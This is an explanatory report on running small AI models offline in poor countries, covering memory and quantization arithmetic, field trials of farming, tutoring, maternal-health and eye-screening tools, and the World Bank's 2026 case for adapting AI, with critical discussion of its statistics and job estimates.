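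Fine-tuning does not have to change every parameter. A language model stores its parameters in large grids, and a grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million of them. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, developers leave the original grid unchanged and train two smaller grids, one of 4,096 by 8 numbers and one of 8 by 4,096. Multiplying these two gives a correction for the whole original grid, but together they contain only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. This saves a lot of GPU memory. The method does not reduce the need for good examples, and a model trained too long on a narrow set of them can get worse at other tasks.

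Quantization stores each of a model's parameters less precisely, without changing how many there are. A 16-bit parameter can take any of 65,536 values, while a 4-bit parameter can take only 16. If the parameters in one part of the model lie between −0.8 and 0.7, a program can fit each into 4 bits by rounding it to the nearest tenth, so that 0.337 becomes 0.3. Many of the rounding errors cancel out across thousands of additions. Using 4 bits usually makes a language model slightly less accurate, and going much lower tends to make it much less accurate.

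### What fits on a cheap phone

A model needs memory, in bytes, equal to its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 3 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 1.5 gigabytes.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million (a leaf classifier) | 10 MB | 5 MB | 2.5 MB |
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |
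| 10 billion | 20 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

Entry-level smartphones have roughly two to four gigabytes of working memory, and the operating system and other apps may take half of it. A model with three billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes 1.5 gigabytes, so it just about fits on a four-gigabyte phone but not on a two-gigabyte one. The actual requirement is somewhat higher, because memory must also hold the scale used to round each group of parameters and a record of the conversation. If every 32 parameters share one 16-bit scale, the average rises to 4.5 bits per parameter and the model's size to 1.7 gigabytes.

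The World Bank gives a more generous picture in its 2026 report:

| Model size | Memory | Where it can run | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 billion parameters | 2–20 GB | Phone or laptop | None |
| 10–100 billion | 20–200 GB | Single server | Local network |
| Over 100 billion | Over 200 GB | Data centre | Constant internet |

The Bank describes these as rounded figures for typical cases. They match 16 bits per parameter, at which a two-billion-parameter model would fill the memory of a four-gigabyte phone. Even quantized to 4 bits, a ten-billion-parameter model would need five gigabytes. So "phone or laptop" is accurate for a good laptop or an expensive phone, but the phones most poor farmers could afford can run only the smallest language models in that row.

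Speed is also a limit, because an ordinary language model has to read nearly all of its parameters from memory to produce each token. A phone that reads ten gigabytes per second could therefore get at most six or seven tokens per second from a 1.5-gigabyte model, about as fast as a person reads. A long answer would take a minute or more and drain the battery, which costs money for people who pay to charge their phones.

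### What small open-weight models can do

Several families of open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, have versions small enough to run on a phone. At the Delhi panel in February 2026, Google promoted Gemma as a basis for tools on laptops and tablets, according to Digital Watch. Google designed Gemma 3n (2025) for phones. It accepts text, pictures and sound, and Google said the smaller of its two sizes needs about two gigabytes of memory. Models this small can summarise a page, translate between widely spoken languages, sort messages by subject and answer common questions.

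Small models have improved quickly. The World Bank cites Stanford University's *AI Index*, which found that the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, about 140 times fewer. Over the same period, the price of output from models this capable fell from about $20 to a few cents per million tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters needs 1.9 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so a model roughly as capable as the original ChatGPT can now run offline on a mid-range phone.

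But the most capable models have improved a great deal since 2022. Small models trail large ones most in complex or open-ended work, such as planning a project or finding a fault in a long computer program. They can also store fewer facts, so a small model may explain malaria well but invent the dose of a rarely used drug. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the model approved documents to consult, but it still has to find the right passage and interpret it correctly.

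A small model trained for a single task can outperform a much larger one. For example, a small model that researchers had fine-tuned on Nigerian Twitter posts was better than a far larger one at flagging hate speech there. Such models fail more often when conditions differ from their training data. One tool for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected over a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics was different. The Bank's rule is to match the model to the risk, so a tool that is good enough for an everyday task may not be good enough to screen for disease.

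Models of every size perform worse in languages with little written data. The World Bank cites tests in which even the largest models did far worse in African languages than in English or French. One cause is that developers have less text to train on. Another is how models split words into fragments called tokens. Developers usually choose tokens by counting which fragments are common in the training text, so an English word may be one token while a word in a rarer language breaks into four or five. A sentence split into three times as many tokens costs three times as much when the price is per token, takes three times as long to process on a phone and uses three times as much of the space the model has for a conversation.

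The Bank cites work in which recent models performed increasingly well in languages such as the 13 official languages of Mali, at modest cost. Fine-tuning can help a small model catch up in a language if someone has collected text or recordings in it. Distillation helps less because the available teacher models are themselves weak in these languages. The Bank expects that companies may not earn enough from adapting models to African languages to justify the work, and this is its main argument for spending public money on it.

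## 2020 to 2026: what field trials of small AI tools found

Public money for adapting models is well spent only if the finished tools help people. The studies behind the Bank's examples of small AI measured very different kinds of help. An app can diagnose a leaf correctly without improving the harvest, and a text service can teach a woman the danger signs of pregnancy without making the birth safer.

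The strongest studies are randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance who gets a tool. The groups with and without the tool should then be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the tool. Researchers often randomise whole schools, villages or clinics, because it is hard to give a tool to one pupil and keep it from the next. Four of the five studies in the table are randomised trials, and the other, on Nuru, mainly tested the tool's accuracy.

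| Tool | Place | Sample | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuru (crop disease) | Tanzania and Kenya | 170 leaf photographs, 60 people | Farmers, farm advisers and researchers | Correct diagnoses |
| Monsoon forecast | Telangana, India | 250 villages | Villages without the forecast | Farmers' decisions and well-being |
| Rori (mathematics) | Ghana | 11 schools, 477 pupils | Schools without Rori | Test scores |
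| PROMPTS (advice to mothers) | Kenya | 40 health facilities, 6,139 women | Facilities that did not offer it | Knowledge and care, from phone surveys |
| Eye screening | Bangladesh | 105 clinic days, 993 patients | Days when every patient saw a specialist | Completed visits per specialist hour |

Fieldwork for all five studies was complete by the end of 2023. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the studies are a poor guide to how well a current model answers questions. They are better evidence about the other things a tool depends on, such as the lighting in a clinic or whether pupils come to school.

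### Cassava leaves and monsoon forecasts

Nuru, the leaf classifier that works offline on a phone, checks cassava for two viral diseases and mite damage. Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues compared its answers with the agreed judgement of ten experts on 170 photographs in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (2020). The 2018 version was right 40 percent of the time on average, and the 2020 version 65 percent. On the same photographs, farm advisers trained in cassava diseases averaged 49 percent and trained farmers 23 percent. Trained researchers reached 86 percent.

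These results support the Bank's statement that Nuru diagnoses diseased leaves better than farm advisers do. But each person had 15 seconds to judge a single photograph on a projector, while an adviser in a field can walk round the plant. The photographs also came from the same coastal part of Tanzania as the 2,756 images Nuru was trained on, so it might do worse elsewhere.

Outdoors, Nuru recognised mosaic disease from a single leaf 59 percent of the time and brown streak disease only 21 percent of the time, partly because some leaves on a sick plant show no symptoms. When the researchers checked six leaves per plant, Nuru detected mosaic disease in 14 of 15 affected plants (93 percent) and brown streak in 11 of 15 (73 percent). The app now recommends checking six leaves.

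Checking more leaves also creates more chances for a false alarm. Nuru classified healthy leaves correctly 90 percent of the time in the field. If its errors were independent and one wrong reading were enough to label a plant diseased, a healthy plant would pass all six checks only 53 percent of the time (0.9^6). The field test included just five healthy plants, too few to show how close the real rate is to this estimate. Farmers control these diseases partly by pulling up infected plants, so a false alarm could lead them to destroy a healthy one.

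The researchers also checked whether the app taught its users anything. Farm advisers in Kenya scored about the same after using it for two weeks (50.5 percent) as they had before (49.9 percent). The researchers did not measure harvests or incomes.

The World Bank reports that users of Virtual Agronomist, an AI advice service in seven African countries, harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who did not use it. The Bank warns that farmers who sign up may be better managers or have more money for fertiliser. More convincing evidence comes from a 2025 randomised evaluation of Ama Krushi, a phone advice service in the Indian state of Odisha. The service increased harvests and reduced severe crop losses, and its benefits were 9 to 15 times its cost.

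Ama Krushi started in 2018 and added AI later, so its success may owe more to the phone than to AI. Phone advice of this kind can cost as little as $0.15 per farmer a year, compared with $30 to $35 for advice in person. The Bank says a conversation with a generative AI adviser costs less than $1, but even at $0.20, one conversation would cost more than a year of the older service.

The trial in Telangana tested a forecast of the monsoon's start. J-PAL, a network of economists who run such trials, reports in its summary, *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, that the forecast came about 40 days ahead, early enough for farmers to change what they planted. The researchers divided 250 villages at random into three groups. According to J-PAL, 497 households in 100 villages got the forecast, while a second group was offered insurance and the third got neither.

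NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India* reports that farmers responded to the forecasts by changing what they produced and how much they invested. The University of Chicago, where some of the researchers work, also reported that insurance led optimistic farmers to invest more but did not help them make better choices.

J-PAL credits the forecast to advances in weather modelling and does not call it AI, so the trial is evidence that farmers can use a good long-range forecast, whatever kind of model produces it. The forecast was right in each of the previous ten years, but in only about 73 percent of years when its makers tested it on half a century of past weather. At that rate, it would be right ten years in a row only about 4 percent of the time, so either the forecast has improved or the run was luck. Farmers who rely on it should still expect it to be wrong in some years.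 PxD, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, registered a further study, in the 2025 growing season, under the title *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*.

### A mathematics tutor in Ghana

Rori's maker, Rising Academies, also runs schools in Ghana. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, randomly chose five of these schools to use Rori and six to go without it. Pupils in the Rori schools used it on a phone for two half-hour sessions a week, during study hall. Both groups took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. The Rori pupils' average score rose from 20.3 correct answers to 25.4, and the other pupils' from 20.2 to 22.3, so the Rori pupils improved by about three more correct answers.

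Researchers compare results from different tests by dividing each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The standard deviation in this trial was a little over eight questions, so the effect was 0.36 standard deviations. Some education researchers call any effect above 0.20 large. An effect of 0.36 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of 64 in every 100 pupils. Henkel and colleagues estimate that serving each additional pupil costs about $5 a year.

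The result is less certain than it looks. The researchers drew lots for schools but analysed the 477 pupils as if they had drawn lots for each one. Pupils in one school share teachers and timetables, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and each pupil adds less information than an independent one would. The usual correction divides the number of pupils by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of pupils per school, here about 43, and ρ is the share of the variation in gains that lies between schools. The paper does not give ρ. If it were 0.1, the divisor would be about 5.2, and the 477 pupils would carry as much information as 91 independent ones. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the three-question gain, would rise from 0.6 questions to 1.4. With only 11 schools, a gain of three questions could then just about be chance.

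Many pupils also missed the second test: 100 of 336 (30 percent) in the Rori schools and 60 of 301 (20 percent) in the others. Those who missed it had scored lower at the start. If the absent pupils in the Rori schools would have improved least, the trial overstates the effect. But some older pupils had full marks on the first test, so their scores could not rise, which makes the effect look smaller.

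The trial compared using Rori with not using it, and the paper describes Rori as extra mathematics instruction. An hour a week with a workbook might have produced part of the gain. To find out what the AI contributes, researchers would need a third group of schools that spent the same hour on ordinary exercises.

### How a test score becomes a year of learning

The Bank says that Rori raised scores by about a year of learning. Henkel and colleagues based that figure on a comparison with pupils who didn't use Rori, who improved by 2.1 questions between tests about seven months apart. Rori pupils improved by three questions more than that, so the researchers put the extra gain at a year of schooling or more.

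To convert the effects of AI tutoring in general into years of schooling, the World Bank uses an estimate from Evans and Yuan (2019) that one standard deviation equals at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries. A recent review found an average effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which converts to 0.56 years (0.12 × 4.7). The same conversion would put Rori's effect at 1.7 years, while another method puts it at a year.

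A larger objection is that converting standard deviations into years of learning depends on how much pupils normally learn. If one standard deviation takes 4.7 years, pupils gain about 0.21 standard deviations in an ordinary year. In a country where they learned twice as fast, the same tutoring effect of 0.12 would equal only 0.28 years. The conversion therefore makes a programme look most effective where schools are worst. It also suggests that pupils learned everything a school year teaches, although the test in Ghana covered only numeracy and algebra from grades 3 to 5. Matthew Baird and John Pane of the RAND Corporation compared several ways of translating test results in 2019. They judged years of learning the worst and preferred percentiles. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations moves the middle pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

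That average comes from 17 estimates in six studies. Ten of the estimates are from the United States, including six from a single programme that alternates human tutors with computer practice. The estimates run from −0.09 to 0.55, and Rori's is the second highest. In a Nigerian trial published in 2025, a chatbot had an effect of 0.31 on the trial's overall test and 0.21 on an end-of-term exam. In Türkiye, pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse after losing access to it than pupils who had never used one. Many had used it to avoid doing the work. A version built to protect learning mostly prevented the harm.

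In the newest trial, reported in the LearnLM Team's *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested a tutoring model with 165 students in five British secondary schools. The model drafted each message, and an expert tutor checked and edited it before sending. Tutors approved 76 percent of the drafts with at most a couple of characters changed, and the students did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. The quality of the drafts is encouraging, but a country that lacks tutors also lacks people to check the messages, and the other 24 percent needed more than a trivial edit.

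### Text messages for mothers in Kenya

PROMPTS sends pregnant women and new mothers free texts timed to their stage of pregnancy, reminds them of appointments and answers their questions. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues recruited 6,139 women at 40 health facilities and invited those at half the facilities to enrol in PROMPTS (*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, 2025). They phoned the women late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth, and about nine in ten answered each time.

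The researchers combined the answers into six indices, such as knowledge and newborn care. Five improved by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, which is a small effect. At the facilities that offered PROMPTS, 48 percent of women had the recommended number of check-ups after the birth, compared with 41 percent at other facilities. They also answered 71 percent of questions about danger signs in pregnancy correctly, compared with 67 percent. The sixth index, for seeking care when a danger sign appeared, did not clearly improve, although encouraging this was one of the service's main aims.

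Jacaranda Health, which runs PROMPTS, estimates that the program costs 74 cents per woman. If seven more women in every 100 get the recommended check-ups, that works out to about $10 for each additional woman who gets them. The cost would still be low if the true effect were half as large.

The true effect might well be smaller than the main estimates, which adjust for differences between the women, such as age and schooling, and between the facilities. Without that adjustment, only the indices for knowledge and newborn care remain statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. The women reported their own behaviour, and the trial was too small to detect effects on illness or death.

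The trial also tested a different AI from the one the Bank describes. In 2021 and 2022, software sorted each question by topic and urgency, sent automatic guidance in about 86 percent of cases, and passed the rest to trained staff. The Bank's 2026 report describes a service that answers through UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda released only in 2024, and cites this trial as evidence for it. The trial supports sending timed messages backed by a help desk, but it can't show whether a generative model gives better answers or makes dangerous mistakes.

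### What a screening alarm means

Cough Against TB, which Wadhwani AI built with India's tuberculosis programme, analyses the sound of a cough on a phone to find people who may have tuberculosis. According to the World Bank, which cites Wadhwani AI's website, it flagged nine in ten people who had the disease. This figure is the tool's sensitivity. It does not measure the tool's specificity, which is the share of healthy people it correctly clears, or how many more patients started treatment.

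Suppose the tool has a specificity of 80 percent and a health service uses it to screen 10,000 people, 50 of whom have tuberculosis. With its sensitivity of 90 percent, the tool flags 45 of the 50 sick people (0.9 × 50). It also flags 1,990 of the 9,950 healthy ones (0.2 × 9,950).

| | Has tuberculosis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 1,990 | 2,035 |
| No alarm | 5 | 7,960 | 7,965 |

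The tool catches nine cases in ten, but only about one alarm in 45 is correct, so an alarm is a poor basis for a diagnosis. The tool could still save a lot of money as a first filter. If a reliable laboratory test cost $10, testing everyone would cost $100,000 and find all 50 cases, at $2,000 each. Testing only the people flagged would cost $20,350 and find 45, at about $450 each. The other five would go home reassured and might infect their families.

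The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the disease is. In a chest clinic where one patient in ten had tuberculosis, the same tool would give 900 correct alarms and 1,800 false ones, so one alarm in three would be right. If a developer reports only sensitivity, a health ministry cannot estimate how many alarms will be false.

The evidence is stronger for software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, which the World Health Organization recommended in 2021. Its value for money depends on what it is compared with. The Indian government assessed one product in the state of Maharashtra and found it more accurate and cheaper than radiologists. In screening camps in Nigeria, adding the software to a symptom check found only eight more cases and raised costs considerably.

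### Eye clinics in Bangladesh and Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, often before the patient notices anything, and can cause blindness. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) tested an American system that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. They randomly assigned clinic days at a busy hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, to two groups. On 51 days, patients whom the system cleared went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, all patients saw a specialist after the system examined them.

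The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour on AI days and 1.14 on other days, an increase of 39.5 percent. Specialists saw about 1.12 diabetes patients an hour on both kinds of day, and the whole gain came from 331 patients whom the AI cleared. The 39.5 percent figure covers only people with diabetes and measures visits per specialist hour, though the Bank describes it as the increase in patients screened per day. Across all the clinic's patients, the increase was about 21 percent.

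Compared with human graders, the system had a sensitivity of 93.9 percent and a specificity of 84.0 percent. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports 87.2 and 90.7 percent for an earlier test in primary-care offices. So in Bangladesh the system caught more disease but raised more false alarms. The false alarms matter less than in the tuberculosis example because the disease was much more common. The published figures imply that about one patient in five had it, that roughly 60 percent of the alarms were correct, and that five or six of the 331 patients sent home had disease that a specialist should have seen. As a precaution, the researchers advised everyone they sent home to have an eye exam in three months instead of the usual twelve.

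The clinic scheduled 0.61 eye treatments per day on AI days and 0.70 on other days, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial therefore shows that AI can help a crowded clinic see more patients, which is valuable where specialists are scarce, but not that it saved anyone's sight. In a separate study in Rwanda, patients were 30 percent more likely to follow a referral when AI graded their photographs than when they had to wait for a human grader. Earlier specialist care could well prevent some blindness.

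In Thailand, nurses had more trouble with a similar tool from Google, which rejected over a fifth of their photographs. Those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy. Better light would have solved this problem more directly than a better or smaller classifier. The system in Bangladesh rejected photographs from only 34 of 993 patients. Staff there had widened every patient's pupils with eye drops, which makes the retina easier to photograph, and the software told them when to retake a photograph. Clinics normally use the drops only when needed, so the rejection rate in everyday use could be higher.

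A model can also fail because the patients are different. A model that British researchers developed to help hospitals sort patients with possible COVID-19 did worse on data from Vietnamese hospitals. Such a model learns which combinations of test results went with the disease in its original hospitals. If another country's hospitals admit sicker patients or use different laboratory equipment, the same results can indicate a different likelihood of disease. Developers can often recover some of the lost accuracy by changing the alarm threshold or fine-tuning the model, but both require local records.

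### Advice from large language models

Language models can advise on almost anything, so how much they help depends heavily on what people ask and what they do with the answer. In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an adviser on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. On average, it made no difference to business results. Owners whose firms were already doing well benefited, while those with struggling firms did worse than similar owners without it. The researchers suggested that the struggling owners had asked about harder problems. The findings cast some doubt on the Bank's hope that AI will make up for scarce skills, because people also need skill to judge the advice.

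Health workers have had similar difficulties. The World Bank summarises three recent studies:

- In a clinical trial in Kenya, a model that sent alerts and feedback to health workers improved their records and their adherence to guidelines, for example on drug doses. Patients' health did not significantly improve.
- In Nigeria, a model did not reliably spot diagnoses that health workers had missed. The health workers found its feedback helpful but could not tell good advice from bad.
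- In Rwanda, researchers tested whether models could decide on referrals from recordings of consultations. Nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

The Nigerian result is a reason not to judge tools by user satisfaction. A health worker who misses a symptom will leave it out of the notes, and a model given only those notes will probably miss it too. The model's advice can still sound sensible to the health worker.

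These studies used general-purpose models that are now old, and newer ones would probably give better advice. In 2024, language models already rivalled general physicians in diagnosing written, simulated cases. The weaker results in clinics suggest that much of the problem lies in the information the model receives and how staff use its answer. A better model can ask follow-up questions to get more information, but it can't examine the patient.

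### How few tools have been tested on patients

The Bank's 2026 report includes a count by Sautmann and Weinert of the evidence on AI in health care. In March 2026, they screened more than 280,000 papers with the help of GPT-5 and found 9,762 about AI-based health tools. Only 57 of these tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a poor setting, and 17 of the 57 measured the tool's effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

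The heading on the Bank's chart says that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure such effects (17 out of 9,762). That is too sweeping, because the count of 17 leaves out hospital tools and trials in well-equipped settings. Among field tests of frontline tools in poor settings, 30 percent measured an effect (17 out of 57). The real problem is that there are so few trials. A health minister who wants to know whether a tool for a particular disease works in clinics like the country's own will usually find none.

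The existing trials probably show better results than an average project would. In four of the five studies in the table at the start of this section, at least one author worked for an organisation that had developed the tool. This doesn't make the results wrong, and developers are often the only people with the money and access to run a trial. But they choose the place and the partners, and disappointing pilots are less likely to reach a journal. The Bank similarly warns that small published pilots of tutoring may overstate its average effect.

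Trials are also slow. The fieldwork on PROMPTS ended in August 2022, but the results came out in February 2025, after Jacaranda had released a new model. No ministry can run a three-year trial for every update. It could run one trial to learn whether the service as a whole changes what people do, then test each new model on a fixed set of local cases before switching to it. Nuru's developers ran this second kind of test in 2020, using the same 170 photographs for the old and new versions of the app. It took little more time than pointing a phone at the photographs on a screen.

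## August 2026: the World Development Report's case for adapting AI

The Bank published *World Development Report 2026* on 4 August 2026, eleven weeks before the Seoul launch. The report makes a broader argument for small AI that doesn't depend on trials of single tools. In the announcement, the World Bank (2026) said that AI could let developing countries do in ten years what might otherwise take a hundred, if their governments act quickly.

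The Bank argues that AI can supply expertise that poor countries lack. But a few companies in a few countries build the most advanced systems, and almost nobody else can afford to. Like earlier digital technology, AI also brings little benefit without complements such as electricity, skills and working institutions. The Bank concludes that a country should first adopt existing tools, then put most of its effort into adapting them to local conditions. Only the few countries that can afford it should try to advance the technology itself.

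### Scarce experts and costly models

Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors for every 10,000 people in 2019, compared with a world average of 16.7. Primary schools have about 40 pupils per teacher in low-income countries and about 15 in high-income countries. Training enough people to close such gaps takes a generation or more.

The World Bank expects AI to extend the available expertise in several ways. Specialists can work faster with it, and nurses can use it to read scans that once needed a specialist. It can also do the hardest parts of an occupation, so that people with less training can enter it, although their wages will fall if demand for the work doesn't grow.

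The best evidence for these gains comes from office jobs, which few workers in low-income countries have. In studies the Bank collected, customer-support agents with an AI assistant produced 15 percent more, professionals finished simple writing tasks in 40 percent less time, and programmers took 56 percent less time. The Bank reports gains of 6 to 88 percent overall, but the 88 percent figure comes from a survey that asked software engineers how productive they felt.

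The Bank recommends that governments start with predictive AI in back offices. Kenya's judiciary uses an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, and in Brazil, models predict which local governments are at higher risk of corruption so that auditors know where to look. This advice is in tension with the Bank's own showcase of small AI, whose five examples, including Rori and PROMPTS, all serve farmers, patients, pupils or callers directly. Three use generative AI.

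The Bank illustrates the cost of building AI with a projection that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. It treats this concentration of investment as both an opportunity and a danger. Because these companies and their rivals pay for the training, a developer in Nairobi can download an open-weight model for free or rent a closed one for a small fee.

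### Why complements take so long

Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings around it, and the Bank expects something similar with AI. It also points out that AI has arrived much faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40, and computers and the internet 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

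But research the Bank cites found that each new general technology widened the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used it. Fixing one shortage often exposes another. In the Thai eye clinics, poor lighting spoiled many photographs, and uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute. One clinic lost its connection for two hours.

Markets do not fill these gaps by themselves. The people with the most to gain often live in poor, thinly populated areas that are the least profitable to connect. Many state power companies have to sell electricity to rural households below cost, so they limit their losses by rationing it. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reported that only 5 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's few data centres are ready for AI.

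Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, wrote in the report's foreword that one in five small firms in six developing economies already used AI chatbots, only modestly below the share in the United States. The survey covered formal firms with at least five workers and left out farms. It therefore missed the most common kind of small business in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where more than half of all workers are self-employed. The gap with the United States was also wider for demanding uses. Among all firms surveyed, 10 percent in the developing countries used AI agents or automated a process with AI, compared with 24 percent in the United States.

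If complements take decades to build, it is hard to see how AI could do a century's work in ten years. The Bank's solution is small AI, such as a voice service on an ordinary phone, which can use complements that already exist. The Bank admits that designing tools this way limits what they can do and how far they can spread.

### Adopt, adapt, advance

| Route | What it means | Example | What it needs | Main risk |
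|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Use a finished tool | A shopkeeper writes adverts with ChatGPT | Power, a connection, basic skills | Poor fit with local conditions |
| Adapt | Fit a tool or model to local conditions | A sowing app that uses local soil and crop data | Also local data, some compute and technical skills | Upkeep costs more than the tool is worth |
| Advance | Build frontier AI | A large model trained from scratch | Chips, data centres, top researchers and billions of dollars | Spending heavily and still falling behind |

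The Bank's examples of advancing include Sarvam in India, Falcon in the United Arab Emirates and InkubaLM, a model trained directly in five African languages. None of these is among the world's most capable models. InkubaLM is a small language model, so training from scratch does not have to mean competing to build the most capable models.

The World Bank says adapting AI will bring most developing countries their biggest benefits. Its evidence is mainly cases in which imported tools failed. In Nigeria, for instance, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended far more laboratory tests than local conditions justified. Such cases show that adaptation can be necessary. To show that it brings larger net benefits than using tools unchanged, researchers would have to compare the same tool with and without local changes and count the cost of making them.

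The Bank gives more weight to adoption than to adaptation in its projections. It calls the pace of adoption the most important determinant of AI's future effects and has no comparable estimate for adaptation. Adaptation probably matters most in medicine, law and farming, where a wrong assumption about local conditions can cause harm. A shopkeeper who wants help with a spreadsheet may need only a chatbot that works in their language.

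Entrepreneurs in developing countries also seem to favour adapting AI over advancing it. The Bank analysed descriptions of more than 3,600 AI start-ups there. About 84 percent adapted existing technology for businesses or consumers, and less than 1 percent worked on advancing AI, for example by building foundation models.

### How many jobs AI could affect

The Bank estimates the share of jobs that generative AI could automate and the share it could complement, meaning it would help workers without replacing them.

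| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Open to automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Open to being complemented | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Either | 20.7% | 32.9% |

Developing countries have roughly three billion workers. If the percentages apply to all of them, about 135 million jobs are open to automation and 490 million could benefit from AI.

Gill's foreword gives different figures, putting the share of jobs susceptible to automation at "less than a tenth" in developing economies and "more than a third" in high-income ones. The first fits 4.5 percent loosely, but the second is more than twice 14.2 percent. The report's chapter on jobs doesn't explain the difference. Gill may have added together both kinds of affected jobs in rich countries, which gives 32.9 percent, just under a third. But the same sum for developing countries is 20.7 percent, so the foreword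 would be comparing two different measures. The foreword may instead use a broader definition of exposure. The 4.5 and 14.2 percent figures are the ones to use, since the Bank explains where they come from.

They come from an index that the International Labour Organization built with NASK, a Polish research institute. The index scores 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations by how feasible it seems to automate each task with generative AI. It then classifies each occupation by the average and spread of its task scores.

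Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. A data-entry clerk has four tasks, which score 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so AI could do most of the job. A shop manager's tasks score 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.31. AI could write the manager's orders but not calm an angry customer. The clerk's job would probably count as one that AI could automate, and the manager's as one that it could complement.

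### What exposure cannot show

The index measures only how much of a job AI could do. The Bank infers from a middling score that AI will help the worker, but the employer may instead hire fewer people. If 100 bookkeepers each serve 10 clients and AI lets each serve 12.5, the same 1,000 clients need only 80 bookkeepers. All 100 keep their jobs only if lower prices attract another 250 clients, and the index doesn't measure that demand.

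Taxes can also encourage employers to automate work rather than hire people to do it. The Bank cites an estimate that American businesses pay less than 5 percent tax on automation equipment and software but have paid about 25 percent on the labour that would do the same work. It advises developing countries to avoid such a difference.

The Bank lists other limits of the index. The scores measure exposure to AI rather than its use, and they depend on human or AI judgement. They describe today's tasks, so they miss new occupations and become outdated as AI improves. The index also draws on Polish descriptions of occupations, and a bookkeeper in Malawi may do different tasks from one in Warsaw. The Bank compared six exposure measures and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.91 between them. This suggests some consistency, but the measures share a method, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

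The totals also depend on the cut-off for counting an occupation as exposed. The Bank counts about a quarter of occupations as exposed. Other researchers have set the cut-off at the median occupation, which by definition makes half of occupations exposed. The Bank reports that its own figures would rise to similar levels with that cut-off.

### What has happened to hiring

Among 84 economies studied, online job advertisements for work that AI could easily replace fell clearly in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release. In poorer countries, the fall was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Online advertisements cover only part of the labour market in poorer countries, where most people work informally.

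Some groups have already lost out. In South Asia, monthly job listings fell by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. In China, the losses disproportionately affected entry-level, well-paid and highly educated workers. One large freelance platform reported 39 percent fewer jobs outsourced to developing countries in 2025, although other studies of outsourcing have found no effect or an increase.

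A country with few jobs at risk from AI can still lose one of its main routes to better-paid work. Outsourcing companies employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

The Bank also shows that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. Its data cover periods ending between 2012 and 2023, so nearly all of that growth came before generative AI was widely used.

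### The growth scenarios

Large gains on single tasks become much smaller across an economy. Among 12,000 European firms, AI adoption raised output per worker by an average of 4 percent between 2019 and 2024. To estimate gains for whole countries, the Bank uses a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu applied to AI. It multiplies the saving on the affected tasks by their share of national output. If AI cuts costs by 15 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of output, productivity rises by

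0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, or 0.75 percent.

Acemoglu's estimate for the United States was 0.66 percent over ten years. Other economists using similar methods but more optimistic assumptions found larger gains. The World Bank extended these estimates to 52 countries, assuming today's mix of jobs and rates of AI use. The gains in advanced economies were more than twice those in developing ones. Lower use of AI explained about two-thirds of the gap, and lower exposure explained the rest.

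The Bank then added these gains to potential growth, the rate at which an economy can expand without overheating. In advanced economies, the yearly rate rises from 1.2 percent to 1.3 percent in the most cautious scenario and 3.6 percent in the most optimistic. In developing economies, it rises from 4.1 percent to at most 4.9 percent. After ten years at the highest rates, an advanced economy would be about 26 percent larger than without AI, and a developing one about 8 percent larger.

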